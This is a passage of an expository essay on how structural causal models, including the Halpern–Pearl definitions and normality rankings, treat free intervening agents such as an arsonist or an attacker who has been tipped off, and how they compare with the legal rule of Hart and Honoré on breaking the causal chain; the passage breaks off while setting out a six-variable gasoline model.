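# Free intervening agents in structural causal models of harm

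## The intervening agent and the language of causal models

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of how some facts depend on others. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable the model explains, one equation that determines its value from the values of the others. Philosophers and computer scientists use such models to define when one event caused another and when an action harmed someone. An intervening agent is a person or system whose decision comes between an earlier act and a harm. Lawyers, and often ordinary people, hold that a free and deliberate decision of this kind "breaks the chain", so that the earlier act no longer counts as a cause of the harm. The models do not give that result on their own, because they represent the decision as one more variable with an equation, and the earlier act usually remains a cause of whatever follows.

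### Two stories

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) uses an example in which Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob starts a fire by throwing a cigarette into it. In one version Bob is careless and has not noticed the gasoline; in the other he is malicious and wants the fire. The example comes from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, the best-known modern statement of the idea that an intervening act can break a causal chain. The facts go back to a 1910 Kentucky lawsuit, Watson v. Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad. According to *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester, 2017), the court held that if the man who dropped his cigar into the gasoline had started the fire deliberately, his act would relieve the party who spilled it of liability.

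In the second story an informant tells a hostile man where a third person is. The hostile man goes there and attacks.

Anne's is an opportunity case because she supplies a condition that Bob's act needs but does not influence his decision. An attacker who does not know where to go does not attack, so the informant's words harm the victim only through the attacker's decision. This makes the tip-off an inducement case, in which the first act causes harm only by influencing the second agent's decision.

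### The rule of Hart and Honoré

Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, quotes the rule from the second edition of the book. A "free, deliberate and informed" human act or omission, intended to exploit the situation that an earlier event created, "negatives causal connection" between that event and the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) reproduces a fuller wording, which also requires that the second person not be acting in concert with the first. The House of Lords relied on that wording in Kennedy (No 2), where one person had prepared a syringe of heroin and another injected himself with it and died. The Lords quashed the first person's manslaughter conviction because the user had made his own voluntary and informed decision.

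The rule's wording distinguishes careless Bob from malicious Bob. Careless Bob does not know about the gasoline, so his act is not informed and he does not intend to exploit anything. Anne's spill therefore remains a cause of the fire. Malicious Bob knows about the gasoline and uses it to start the fire he wants, so under the rule Anne's spill no longer counts as a cause.

This holds however likely Bob's act was. Summers finds two principles in the book, abnormality and choice. Under the abnormality principle, people pick out as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of events, so a short circuit causes a house fire and the oxygen in the air does not. Under the choice principle, they give a special place to a voluntary act intended to bring about what happened, and Hart and Honoré applied this even to acts that were natural and probable in the circumstances. In Simester's example,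 a man beats another unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of the city, foreseeing that a member of a rival gang may find him. One does, and shoots him dead. In criminal law the first man has not killed anyone, although tort law would typically hold him liable for the death. A formal account that breaks the chain only when the later act is unusual would capture abnormality but not choice.

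Much depends here on the meaning of "voluntary". The lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* define a fully voluntary act as one that does not result from defective muscular control, lack of consciousness or knowledge, duress or a predicament the first agent created, or the absence of a fair choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), Honoré described this sense as broad and Aristotelian, and acknowledged that it had attracted criticism. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton, whom Summers quotes, suspected that Hart and Honoré had narrowed the word until it fitted the decided cases. Summers answers that she offers no more evidence about ordinary usage than they did.

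Hart and Honoré did not think every voluntary act breaks the causal chain. If the first agent gave the second a reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading him, they spoke of "inducing" or "procuring" the act, and the first agent remained linked to the harm even though the second acted freely. When someone merely provides an opportunity, the second agent's voluntary act normally breaks the chain. It does not when people are known to exploit that kind of opportunity, as when a driver leaves a car unlocked in an area with many thefts. Simester cites a similar English case, Stansbie v Troman, in which a decorator went out for two hours, left the front door of the house unlocked, and was held liable for what a thief took.

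The tip-off is harder to place in this scheme. The informant neither bribes nor urges the attacker, who was already hostile, and the tip adds only a fact. *Causation in the Law*, the newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists as one condition for a break that the later actor act independently of any motive the earlier one supplied. The attacker's motive is his own, so a lawyer could reasonably class the tip as an opportunity. In a causal model, however, the tip influences the attacker's decision, whereas the spill does not influence Bob's. "Inducement case" is therefore a wider term than Hart and Honoré's "inducing" because it covers any influence on the decision, whether or not that influence is a reason to do harm.

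Some opponents of the rule would not draw the line at voluntariness. Joel Feinberg, whose view *Novus Actus and Beyond* adopts, saw nothing odd in one person causing another's voluntary act. He thought that the more expectable the later act was, the less easily it breaks the causal link to the earlier one, so a tip to a man known to be violent would probably remain a cause of the attack. Thomson (1987), in *Causality and Rights*, objected instead that Hart and Honoré describe when people will say that one thing caused another, which leaves open what did cause it.

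The rule still gives a formal account a fairly definite target. Anne should count as a cause when Bob is careless but not when he is malicious, and a person who persuades or bribes an attacker should always count as one.

### Variables, equations and contexts

A variable stands for something that could have gone more than one way, and its values stand for the ways. The gasoline story needs three:

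- A is 1 if Anne spills the gasoline, and 0 if she does not.
- B is 1 if Bob throws the cigarette, and 0 if he does not.
- F is 1 if there is a fire, and 0 if there is none.

McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that the values of a variable must exclude each other and cover every possibility, so that the variable always has exactly one value. Different variables must also stand for distinct things. "Bob throws the cigarette" and "Bob throws the cigarette hard" could not be separate variables, because nobody could make the second true while keeping the first false.

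The fire needs both the gasoline and the cigarette, so its equation is

F = min(A, B),

where min picks out the smaller of the two numbers. F is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Had either been enough to start a fire, the equation would have been F = max(A, B), with the larger number. The equals sign works as it does in a computer program, where it assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left. Nothing runs the other way. If a fire starts because of a faulty cable, that does not make it true that Anne spilled anything.

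Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. A and B are endogenous, and their values depend on two exogenous variables. U_A stands for everything that determines whether Anne spills, and U_B for everything that determines whether Bob throws, so the equations are A = U_A and B = U_B. A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. In the story as told, the context is U_A = 1 and U_B = 1.

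Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, defines a causal model in general as a pair consisting of a signature and a set of functions. The signature lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the possible values of each. Each endogenous variable has one function, which gives its value from the values of the other variables. Halpern considers only models without loops, in which no variable affects itself by way of others. In such a model, each context has exactly one solution, which a reader can find by working through the equations in order. In the gasoline model, A = 1 and B = 1, so F = min(1, 1) = 1, and there is a fire.

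These equations leave out many details, such as the need for oxygen and the fact that cigarettes often fail to ignite gasoline. A modeller can add variables for these details, or can build them into the equation, as Halpern and Hitchcock do in a similar example about a forest fire. If they are built in, F = min(A, B) holds under the actual conditions and is not a general law about cigarettes.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

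The main use of the equations is to work out what would have happened if something had been different. To find out, one performs an intervention, which replaces the equation for a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The notation for fixing X at x is do(X = x).

Suppose Anne had not spilled the gasoline. The intervention do(A = 0) replaces A = U_A with A = 0. It leaves Bob's equation unchanged, so B = U_B = 1 and he still throws his cigarette. The fire's equation gives F = min(0, 1) = 0. The counterfactual "if Anne had not spilled the gasoline, there would have been no fire" is therefore true in this model, because its second half holds once an intervention makes its first half true.

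Intervening on a variable changes what comes after it but nothing that comes before it. Under do(F = 0), A and B both remain 1. If something had prevented the fire, Anne would still have spilled the gasoline, so it would be a mistake to infer from the absence of a fire that she had been more careful.

The tip-off model also has three variables. T is 1 if the informant talks, K is 1 if the hostile man attacks, and H is 1 if the victim suffers harm. The equations are T = U_T, K = T and H = K, with U_T = 1. The equation K = T encodes the man's hostility, since he attacks if and only if he learns where the victim is.

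| Story | Intervention | Earlier act | Later act | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | none | A = 1 | B = 1 | F = 1 |
| Gasoline | do(A = 0) | A = 0 | B = 1 | F = 0 |
| Gasoline | do(B = 0) | A = 1 | B = 0 | F = 0 |
| Tip-off | none | T = 1 | K = 1 | H = 1 |
| Tip-off | do(T = 0) | T = 0 | K = 0 | H = 0 |
| Tip-off | do(K = 0) | T = 1 | K = 0 | H = 0 |

Bob would have acted the same way without the spill, but the attack would not have happened without the tip. A causal model can represent the distinction between opportunity and inducement in this way.

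The gasoline model depends on a choice about what Bob would do if Anne spilled nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock assume he would still throw his cigarette, though they admit that their stipulations on this point are somewhat arbitrary. A malicious Bob might well throw it only because the gasoline is there, in which case the right equation would be B = A and the story would become an inducement case. Under either assumption, there would be no fire without the spill (F = 0).

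The terms "intervening agent" and "intervention" are easy to confuse. In causal modelling, an intervention is an independent process that overrides a variable's usual causes, and Halpern and Hitchcock stress that it need not involve a human being. Intervening agents such as Bob and the attacker do not perform interventions in this sense, because they are part of the model and their equations stay intact.

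### The but-for test

The but-for test is the simplest way to get from counterfactuals to causes. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in tort and criminal law. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In a model, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if X and Y actually have those values and, for some other value x′, the intervention do(X = x′) would change the value of Y.

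The table already gives the answers for both stories. Anne's spill and Bob's throw are each but-for causes of the fire, and the tip and the attack are each but-for causes of the victim's harm. The calculation is the same whether Bob is careless or malicious.

Courts would accept this analysis but add a further requirement. Anglo-American law conventionally requires both cause in fact, for which it mostly uses the but-for test, and "proximate" or "legal" cause, which limits how far responsibility extends. Whether an intervening act breaks the causal chain is a question of proximate cause. Anne meets the first requirement whatever Bob is like, but she fails the second if he is malicious. The equations have a counterpart only to cause in fact.

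The but-for test is known to fail as a definition of cause when two acts are each sufficient for the harm. Honoré's entry gives the example of two huntsmen who fire independently and at the same moment, killing a third person. Either shot would have been enough. Let G1 and G2 stand for the shots and D for the death, with the equation D = max(G1, G2). In the actual context, all three variables have the value 1. Under do(G1 = 0), D = max(0, 1) = 1, so the victim still dies, and the same is true under do(G2 = 0). Neither shot is therefore a but-for cause of the death. Yet it seems plain that each huntsman should answer for it, and courts do hold both parties liable when two culpable people each do something sufficient for the harm.

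Theorists have proposed several repairs. The philosopher J.L. Mackie held that the two shots together are the cause, which is of little use to a court that must establish each person's responsibility separately. Under the NESS test, proposed by the legal theorist Richard Wright, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The first shot counts as a cause because it belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the second. Similarly, definitions based on structural models allow us to test whether the death depends on the first shot in a changed situation, here one in which the second huntsman does not fire. With G2 held at 0, the death does depend on G1. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause is the leading version, and much of its detail restricts which changes a modeller may make.

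The restrictions matter because without them the device can count events as causes when they are not. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case of Wright's in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Sharon shoots Victoria before the poison works. If we remove the poison, the shot correctly counts as a cause of death. But removing the shot in the same way would make the poison count as a cause too, even though it did not kill Victoria.

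All of these repairs address cases where the test misses causes, but with an intervening agent it counts one too many. Anne's spill passes the plain but-for test without any appeal to changed situations, so a more generous definition will not exclude it.

Adding detail about Bob's decision does not obviously help either. In Halpern's forest-fire example, a single exogenous variable covers both the humidity and temperature that determine whether lightning strikes and the psychology that determines whether an arsonist drops a match. If a lightning strike replaces Bob, the equation is still F = min(A, B) and every counterfactual is unchanged. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, where two cases have the same pattern of dependence but people judge their causes differently. A definition that uses only the equations and the context has to treat careless Bob, malicious Bob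 and the lightning alike.

Modeling a free act as an intervention gives the wrong results. It does fit the view of Glanville Williams, the criminal lawyer whose account of the rule the Lords cited in Kennedy (No 2). He thought a volitional act starts a new chain of causation whatever happened before it, and do(B = 1) cuts B off from everything before it. But with B fixed at 1, the fire's equation reduces to F = A, and Anne is as much a cause as ever. With K fixed at 1, the attack happens whether or not anyone talks, so the informant no longer counts as a cause. Neither would someone who had bribed the attacker, because the bribe would have the same place in the equations. Hart and Honoré wanted malicious Bob's act to stop Anne from counting as a cause, and they wanted the briber to remain one. If nothing in the equations distinguishes a person's choice from other variables, and cutting the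 choice off from its causes removes the wrong people, it is unclear where a break could come from.

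## How a model represents a decision, and why the first act stays a cause

The definition of actual cause has no condition that treats choices differently from other events, so the attacker's decision does not break the causal chain merely because it is a choice. A modeller can exclude the informant's act as a cause only by writing an equation for the attacker's choice that misdescribes what the attacker would have done. A second agent's decision can still change whether the first act counts as a cause, but for reasons that would apply equally to a machine.

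### The modified definition, clause by clause

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and this "modified" version is the easiest to apply. Let φ stand for the outcome, such as F = 1, and X = x for the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

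- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happen.
- AC2: there is another value x′ of X, and a set W of endogenous variables with actual values w, such that φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w).
- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2 by itself.

AC1 rules out acts nobody performed and harms that never happened. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

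AC2 modifies the but-for test by letting a modeller hold a set W of other variables at their actual values w while changing X to x′, even where the equations would have changed those variables. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Halpern calls the combination of W, w and x′ a witness, and the word also refers to the counterfactual world that the combination describes.

When the two huntsmen fire at the same moment, neither shot alone satisfies AC2, but the victim lives if neither fires. The pair of shots is therefore a cause, and each shot is "part of a cause". Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense.

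AC2 allows the alternative x′ to be unrealistic. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a man in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit combination. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because entering the right combination was a possible alternative, even though he had no realistic chance of finding it. If anything, the definition counts too many choices as causes.

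### How the 2005 version differs

The 2005 version, in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, also allows a modeller to set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. Each huntsman's shot is then a cause on its own.

This permission alone would allow far too many causes, so AC2 has a second part. The modeller divides the endogenous variables into W and the rest, Z, which contains X and, roughly, the process that connects X to the outcome. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur when any subset of W is set to its new values and any subset of Z is set to its actual values.

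The 2005 revision added the words "any selection of the variables in W" because of the following case. One man loads another's gun. The second man does not shoot, but a third loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. The 2001 version required the outcome to still occur only when all the variables in W took their new values at once. Suppose that the second man shoots and the third does not. The death now depends on whether the first man loaded the gun, so he counts as a cause under the 2001 version, even though nobody actually fired the gun he loaded. The 2005 version blocks this result, because the prisoner lives if only the third man's behaviour changes. The modified version blocks it more simply, because the second man did not in fact shoot and a modeller may not suppose that he did.

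In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) complains that the second half of AC2, which is meant to capture the idea that a cause suffices for its effect, grew out of repairs to counterexamples, and that nobody has argued that it does capture this idea. The modified version doesn't need the second half, because it holds automatically when the variables in W keep their actual values.

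Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two earlier ones. He also proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three, so a first act that passes the but-for test remains a cause when another agent intervenes. The proof of this second result takes W, the set of variables held fixed, to be empty. AC2 requires only that some witness exists, so allowing more variables to be held fixed can add causes but cannot remove any that the but-for test finds.

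### The two stories under the definition

In the gasoline story, Anne's spill meets AC1 because the spill and the fire both happened. It meets AC2 with W empty because it is a but-for cause of the fire, and AC3 because it is a single event. Bob's throw is a cause for the same reasons.

For the tip-off it helps to give the man's hostility a variable of its own, where the simpler model built it into the equation K = T. Let M be 1 if he means the victim harm. The equations are then

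K = min(T, M) and H = K,

with T = 1 and M = 1 in the actual context. Under do(T = 0), K = min(0, 1) = 0 and H = 0. The tip is a but-for cause of the harm, and so are the hostility and the attack.

The informant's act is a cause of the harm because the empty set supplies a witness, and one witness is enough. Someone might try to exonerate the informant by holding the attack fixed at K = 1, on the ground that it was the man's own decision. The victim then suffers harm whatever the informant does, but this shows only that W = {K} supplies no witness.

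None of the three conditions refers to the kind of thing a variable represents, so the problem of isomorphism remains. Under the 2005 definition, Halpern and Pearl count each of two arsonists as a cause of a forest fire, and Halpern likewise counts a lightning strike as a cause when it replaces one of the arsonists.

Anne's negligence remains a cause even when the model includes Bob's motive. Halpern and Hitchcock give the gasoline story separate variables for Anne's negligence, Bob's carelessness and Bob's malice. In the malicious version, if Anne's negligence is set to 0, she spills nothing and there is no fire, so her negligence is still a cause, along with Bob's malice. To distinguish the careless Bob from the malicious one, they add a ranking of worlds by normality, which is not part of the equations.

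### Three ways to write a decision

So far the attacker's decision has been a function of earlier events, K = min(T, M). The equation specifies what he would do if he were hostile and knew where to go, and what he would do otherwise. It does not imply that the tip and his character compelled him, because what a person would do in each case can be settled without anyone forcing him to do it.

A modeller can also make the decision a root variable, which depends only on its own exogenous variable. Bob's throw has this form in the equation B = U_B. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) uses both forms in a story about two children with stones. Suzy's throw is taken as given, while Billy throws if and only if Suzy does not. Both children act deliberately, and the forms differ only in whether the decision depends on anything else in the model.

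Making a decision a root variable has the same effect here as fixing it by an intervention, so Anne remains a cause and the informant does not. With K = U_K, the informant is not a cause only because the model implies that the man would have attacked even without knowing where his victim was. Hitchcock treats implying only true counterfactuals as a basic condition on any model, and this model fails it. A modeller who wants part of the man's conduct to be free of outside influence can instead make his hostility M a root variable, which the equation K = min(T, M) already allows. Under that equation, the tip is a cause.

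The remaining option combines a function with a response type, a hidden exogenous variable that specifies what the agent would do under each possible earlier act. Halpern and Pearl let the exogenous variables cover whatever makes the equations deterministic, such as the dryness of the wood in a forest fire. A response type does the same job for a person. With two possible acts by the informant and two by the hostile man, there are four types:

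| Response type | If the informant is silent | If the informant talks | Is the tip a but-for cause of the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | no attack | no attack | there is no attack to explain |
| Attacks only if told | no attack | attack | yes |
| Attacks either way | attack | attack | no |
| Attacks only if not told | attack | no attack | no, since the tip prevents it |

Once the informant has talked and the man has attacked, the man must be either the type who attacks only if told or the type who attacks either way. The tip was a but-for cause if he is the first type, but not if he is the second. A free agent could be either type, so the fact that he chose freely doesn't determine whether the tip was a but-for cause.

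### Freedom as chance

A believer in free will may reply that people are not so predictable, and that a model should give the attack a probability instead of a fixed value. Suppose the attack has probability 0.30 if the informant talks and 0.01 if the informant is silent. Halpern and Pearl handle such cases by keeping the equations deterministic and putting a probability on the contexts, which here means a probability for each response type.

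Let *a* be the probability that the man attacks either way, *b* the probability that he attacks only if told, and *c* the probability that he attacks only if not told. The tip makes the difference in exactly the cases that *b* covers. If the informant talks, the man attacks when he is of the "either way" or the "only if told" type. If the informant is silent, he attacks when he is of the "either way" or the "only if not told" type. So

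*a* + *b* = 0.30

*a* + *c* = 0.01

The first equation gives *b* = 0.30 − *a*. Since *a* cannot be negative, *b* is at most 0.30. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* − *c* = 0.29, or *b* = 0.29 + *c*. Since *c* cannot be negative either, *b* is at least 0.29.

Both limits are attainable. If nobody would attack only when not told, then *c* = 0, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.29. If nobody is of the type that attacks either way, then *a* = 0, *c* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.30. No experiment that yields only these two figures could narrow the range further, because nobody can observe the same man both with and without the tip. The lower limit is more plausible in this story, as it is hard to imagine a man who attacks only because nobody told him where to go.

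The informant's position looks worse after the attack. Given that the informant talked and the man attacked, the probability that he would not have attacked without the tip is *b*/0.30, which is at least 0.29/0.30, or about 97 per cent. This assumes that the man's type does not affect whether the informant talks, so the calculation would be different for an informant who sought out men already on their way to the victim.

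The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about what the man would have done had the informant kept quiet. Some people who believe in free will would deny this. On their view, the 0.30 is a real chance, and no hidden type determines his choice.

Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic extension of the Halpern–Pearl definition (2017) can accommodate that view. It requires the act to raise the probability of the outcome when suitable variables are held fixed, whereas the original requires that the outcome would not have occurred without the act. The probability with the act must also stay higher than the probability without it when any of the events between act and outcome are added to the case with the act at their actual values. The tip-off meets both conditions, because it raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.30, and to 1 if we add that the man did attack.

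The requirement about intermediate events is needed because raising an effect's probability is not enough for causation. Fenton-Glynn, writing as Glynn (2011) in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, notes that some probability-raisers are not causes and some causes do not raise the probability of their effects. If the informant had posted the address and the man had run into the victim by accident before the letter arrived, posting it would have made an attack more likely but would not have caused the one that occurred. Fenton-Glynn's definition correctly excludes posting the letter as a cause once the model has a variable for whether the man reads it. With that variable at its actual value, unread, posting the letter does not raise the probability of the attack.

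In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), Sander Beckers lets an equation allow several values for a variable, without assigning them probabilities. The standard approach allows only one value. Suppose that a hostile man who gets the tip may or may not attack, but cannot attack without it. Under do(T = 0) the only possible value of K is 0, so the victim would have been safe. The tip is therefore a but-for cause of the harm, even though it did not guarantee the attack. If he might also have attacked without the tip, do(T = 0) leaves two possible worlds, and we can say only that he might have stayed at home. This helps the informant somewhat, but it would help just as much if the attacker were an unreliable machine.

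Under Beckers's semantics, Bob's decision does not have to be "rolled again" when we imagine that Anne spilled nothing, because whatever an equation actually produced stays the same in the counterfactual world so long as its inputs do. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) defines the counterfactuals differently and argues that only its own version preserves the predictive power of causal statements. Anne's position is the same on either approach, since without the gasoline nothing Bob does starts a fire. Beckers later built an account of actual causation on his models in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), leaving a probabilistic version to future work.

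Chance does not break the chain because the but-for test concerns whether the tip was necessary for the attack. If the attacker chose freely, the tip did not make the attack inevitable, so it was not sufficient. It can still have been necessary, since a free choice can depend on information that the chooser would otherwise have lacked.

Halpern and Pearl considered a definition that also requires sufficiency, which they called strong causation. Under it, X = x must produce the outcome whatever values the variables in W take. When W is empty there is nothing to vary, so every but-for cause meets this requirement. They reach the same result for two arsonists whose matches are both needed to burn the forest. Each man is a strong cause, provided the other man's match belongs to Z and not to W. Anne's and Bob's acts are related in the same way.

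### When the second decision does change the verdict

Suppose the man already knew the address and was about to set out when the informant called. His decision no longer depends on the tip, so the equation is K = M. Under do(T = 0) he still attacks, and the victim is still harmed if we also hold M or K at its actual value of 1. The tip is therefore neither a cause nor part of one. A lawyer might well say that the attacker's independent decision relieved the informant. The model gives the same result, but it does so because the decision was independent of the tip, and the result would be the same if a time bomb that was already ticking had taken the attacker's place.

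Now suppose that a second informant stood ready to talk if the first did not. Let T₁ and T₂ be 1 if the first and second informants talk. The equations are

T₂ = 1 − T₁, K = max(T₁, T₂) and H = K.

In the actual case, the first informant talks, the second stays silent, and the man attacks. The but-for test fails because under do(T₁ = 0) the second informant talks and the attack still happens. Under AC2, however, we can hold the second informant's silence fixed. Under do(T₁ = 0, T₂ = 0) the man never learns the address and H = 0, so the first informant's tip is a cause.

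The case has the same structure as one in Hitchcock (2001), *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. A trainee assassin shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. Hitchcock's definition, which is similar to Halpern and Pearl's, also holds fixed that the supervisor did not shoot, so the victim's death depends on whether the trainee shoots. In both stories, the witness is a world in which a person does the opposite of what he would really have done there. The definition allows this for decisions as for anything else, though a normality ranking might rule it out.

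The second informant's mere readiness to talk is not a cause of the harm. If we add a variable for that readiness, the victim is harmed whatever its value, because the first informant has already talked.

"He would have attacked anyway" can mean that the attacker already had the address, or that he would have looked it up if nobody had told him. In the second case, he did use the informant's tip. If the model has a variable for looking up the address, with the actual value 0, a modeller can hold it at 0, and the tip becomes a cause for the same reason as before. If the model leaves the variable out, the tip is not a cause. Whether the tip is a cause therefore depends on how much of the attacker's alternative plan the modeller chooses to represent.

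A third kind of case concerns whether causation is transitive, that is, whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. In Hitchcock's version, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand shortly before he has to press a detonator, so he presses it with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion, but it would be odd to say that the bite caused the explosion.

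Hitchcock's model has a variable D for the bite and a variable P with three values: 0 if the man does not press, 1 if he presses with his right hand and 2 if he presses with his left. E is 1 if the bomb explodes. The equations are

P = 1 + D and E = min(P, 1).

The actual values are D = 1, P = 2 and E = 1. Without the bite, P would have been 1, so the bite is a but-for cause of P = 2. If P had been 0, there would have been no explosion, so P = 2 is a but-for cause of E = 1. But the bite is not a cause of the explosion, because under do(D = 0) E is still 1, whether P changes to 1 or is held at 2.

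The chain from the bite to the explosion fails because the bite only moves P from 1 to 2 and the bomb explodes at either value, not because the man chooses to use his other hand. In the tip-off, the informant's silence would have moved K to 0, the only value at which the victim is unharmed. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives conditions under which the first event in a chain does cause the last. A tip can also fail to cause harm in the way the bite does. If the man is already waiting for the victim and a tip merely persuades him to use a knife instead of a club, the tip causes the knife attack and the knife attack causes the injury, but the tip does not cause the victim to be injured, though it may well have caused the injury to be a stab wound.

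Halpern and Pearl give an example in which one doctor's decision depends on another's. A doctor treats a patient on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. A second dose would have been fatal. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor not to treat the patient, and that omission causes the patient to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, since without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would have lived anyway.

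These verdicts depend on the choice of variables. If the terrorist's two hands have separate variables, a modeller can hold "does not press with the right hand" at its actual value and suppose that there was no bite. In the equations, he then presses with neither hand, so the bite becomes a cause of the explosion. Hitchcock rejects this model because a man who wants the bomb to explode, and has not used his right hand, would presumably use his left whether or not a dog had bitten him. The verdict also changes if D has an additional value for a severe mauling, after which the terrorist could not press with either hand. The bite is then a but-for cause, because there is no explosion under one of the alternatives. Hitchcock accepts that verdict for anyone who considers the mauling a serious possibility, and would otherwise leave the mauling out of the model.

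The unwanted model is not always so easy to dismiss. In another of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a stone at a window and Billy, who does not want the window to break, blocks it. Her throw causes his block, and his block keeps the window intact, but few people would say that her throw kept it intact. In the simplest model, it doesn't count as a cause. But we can add a variable for whether the stone is in flight at a point too late for Billy to react. If we then hold that variable at its actual value and suppose that Suzy never threw, Billy sees nothing to block, a stone appears in mid-air, and the window breaks. This is a valid witness under AC2, so Suzy's throw now counts as a cause of the window's survival. Halpern and Pearl responded by allowing some combinations of interventions to be marked impermissible in a model, and several later writers, Halpern and Hitchcock among them, discount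 such worlds as abnormal. Hitchcock points out that on either approach, actual causation depends on more than the equations.

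## Normality rankings and the case of the spilled gasoline

Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ordering to a causal model, which ranks possible worlds from more to less normal. The equations still determine what would have happened under each intervention. The ordering limits which of these possibilities can show that one event caused another, so two stories with the same equations can have different causes. They offer this as a way to model the legal judgment that Anne is not a cause of the fire when Bob is malicious, but their calculation shows only that Bob's malice is a better cause than Anne's negligence, which still counts as a cause.

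### Typical values and normal worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock call the value of a single variable typical or atypical, and a whole world more or less normal. A world is an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable. A value may be typical because it is frequent, because morality, law or an institution's policy calls for it, or because it reflects how a machine or an organ is supposed to work. They use one ordering for all these norms because people often use one kind of norm as a stand-in for another.

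When a variable depends on others in the model, its typical behaviour is to follow its equation, unless the modeller has a specific reason to say otherwise. So if a cigarette thrown into spilled gasoline starts a fire, the fire adds no abnormality beyond that of the spill and the throw.

The ordering is a partial preorder, written s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. If at least one variable has a more typical value in s than in s′, and none has a less typical value, then s is more normal. If some variables favour s and others favour s′, the two worlds are incomparable, unless the modeller has reason to treat one departure from the typical as worse than another. The modeller leaves incomparable worlds unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally normal.

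These rules save a lot of work, since even six yes-or-no variables produce 64 worlds to rank. A companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), addresses the problem that an ordering written out in full would be too cumbersome for people to use.

In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the normality ordering does not affect which counterfactuals are true, although some philosophers, including Peter Menzies, had given normality that role. The equations describe objective dependence, which someone could in principle test by intervening, while the ordering represents the norms and context that also shape people's causal judgments.

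### Which witnesses count

The extended definition adds to AC2 of the 2005 definition of actual cause the requirement that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock connect this requirement with an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine an event not happening, they change what was exceptional about it rather than what was routine.

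A lit match in ordinary air shows how the requirement works. Let M be 1 if someone lights the match, let O be 1 if oxygen is present, and let F = min(M, O) represent the fire. The match and the oxygen are both but-for causes. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen, no lit match and no fire, which is at least as normal as what happened. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is much less normal. So the match counts as a cause and the oxygen does not. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would count too.

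A witness also fails if its normality can't be compared with that of the actual world. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because he would have died in a world with poison and no antidote. That world is less typical than the actual one in what the assassin does, but more typical in what the bodyguard does. Neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

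Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to grade the causes that remain. A cause may have several witnesses, and a best witness is one that no other exceeds in normality. They rank causes by their best witnesses, and expect people to be more willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal, and less willing when a rival candidate ranks as high or higher. When people speak of "the" cause, they mean the highest-ranked one. A legal rule that breaks the causal chain needs the first use of the ordering, because grading causes doesn't exclude any of them.

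### The six-variable gasoline model

Halpern and Hitchcock build their full model of the story from six variables:

- AN is 1 if Anne is negligent.
- AS is 1 if Anne spills the gasoline.
- BC is 1 if Bob is careless, meaning that he does not notice the gasoline.
- BM is 1 if Bob is malicious.
- BT is 1 if Bob throws the cigarette.
- F is 1 if there is a fire.

Each variable is 0 otherwise. The equations are

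AS = AN,

BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS),

F = min(AS, BT).

Under the second equation, Bob throws his cigarette if he has not noticed the gasoline, if he wants a fire, or if there is no gasoline. He holds back only if he sees the spill and does not want a fire.

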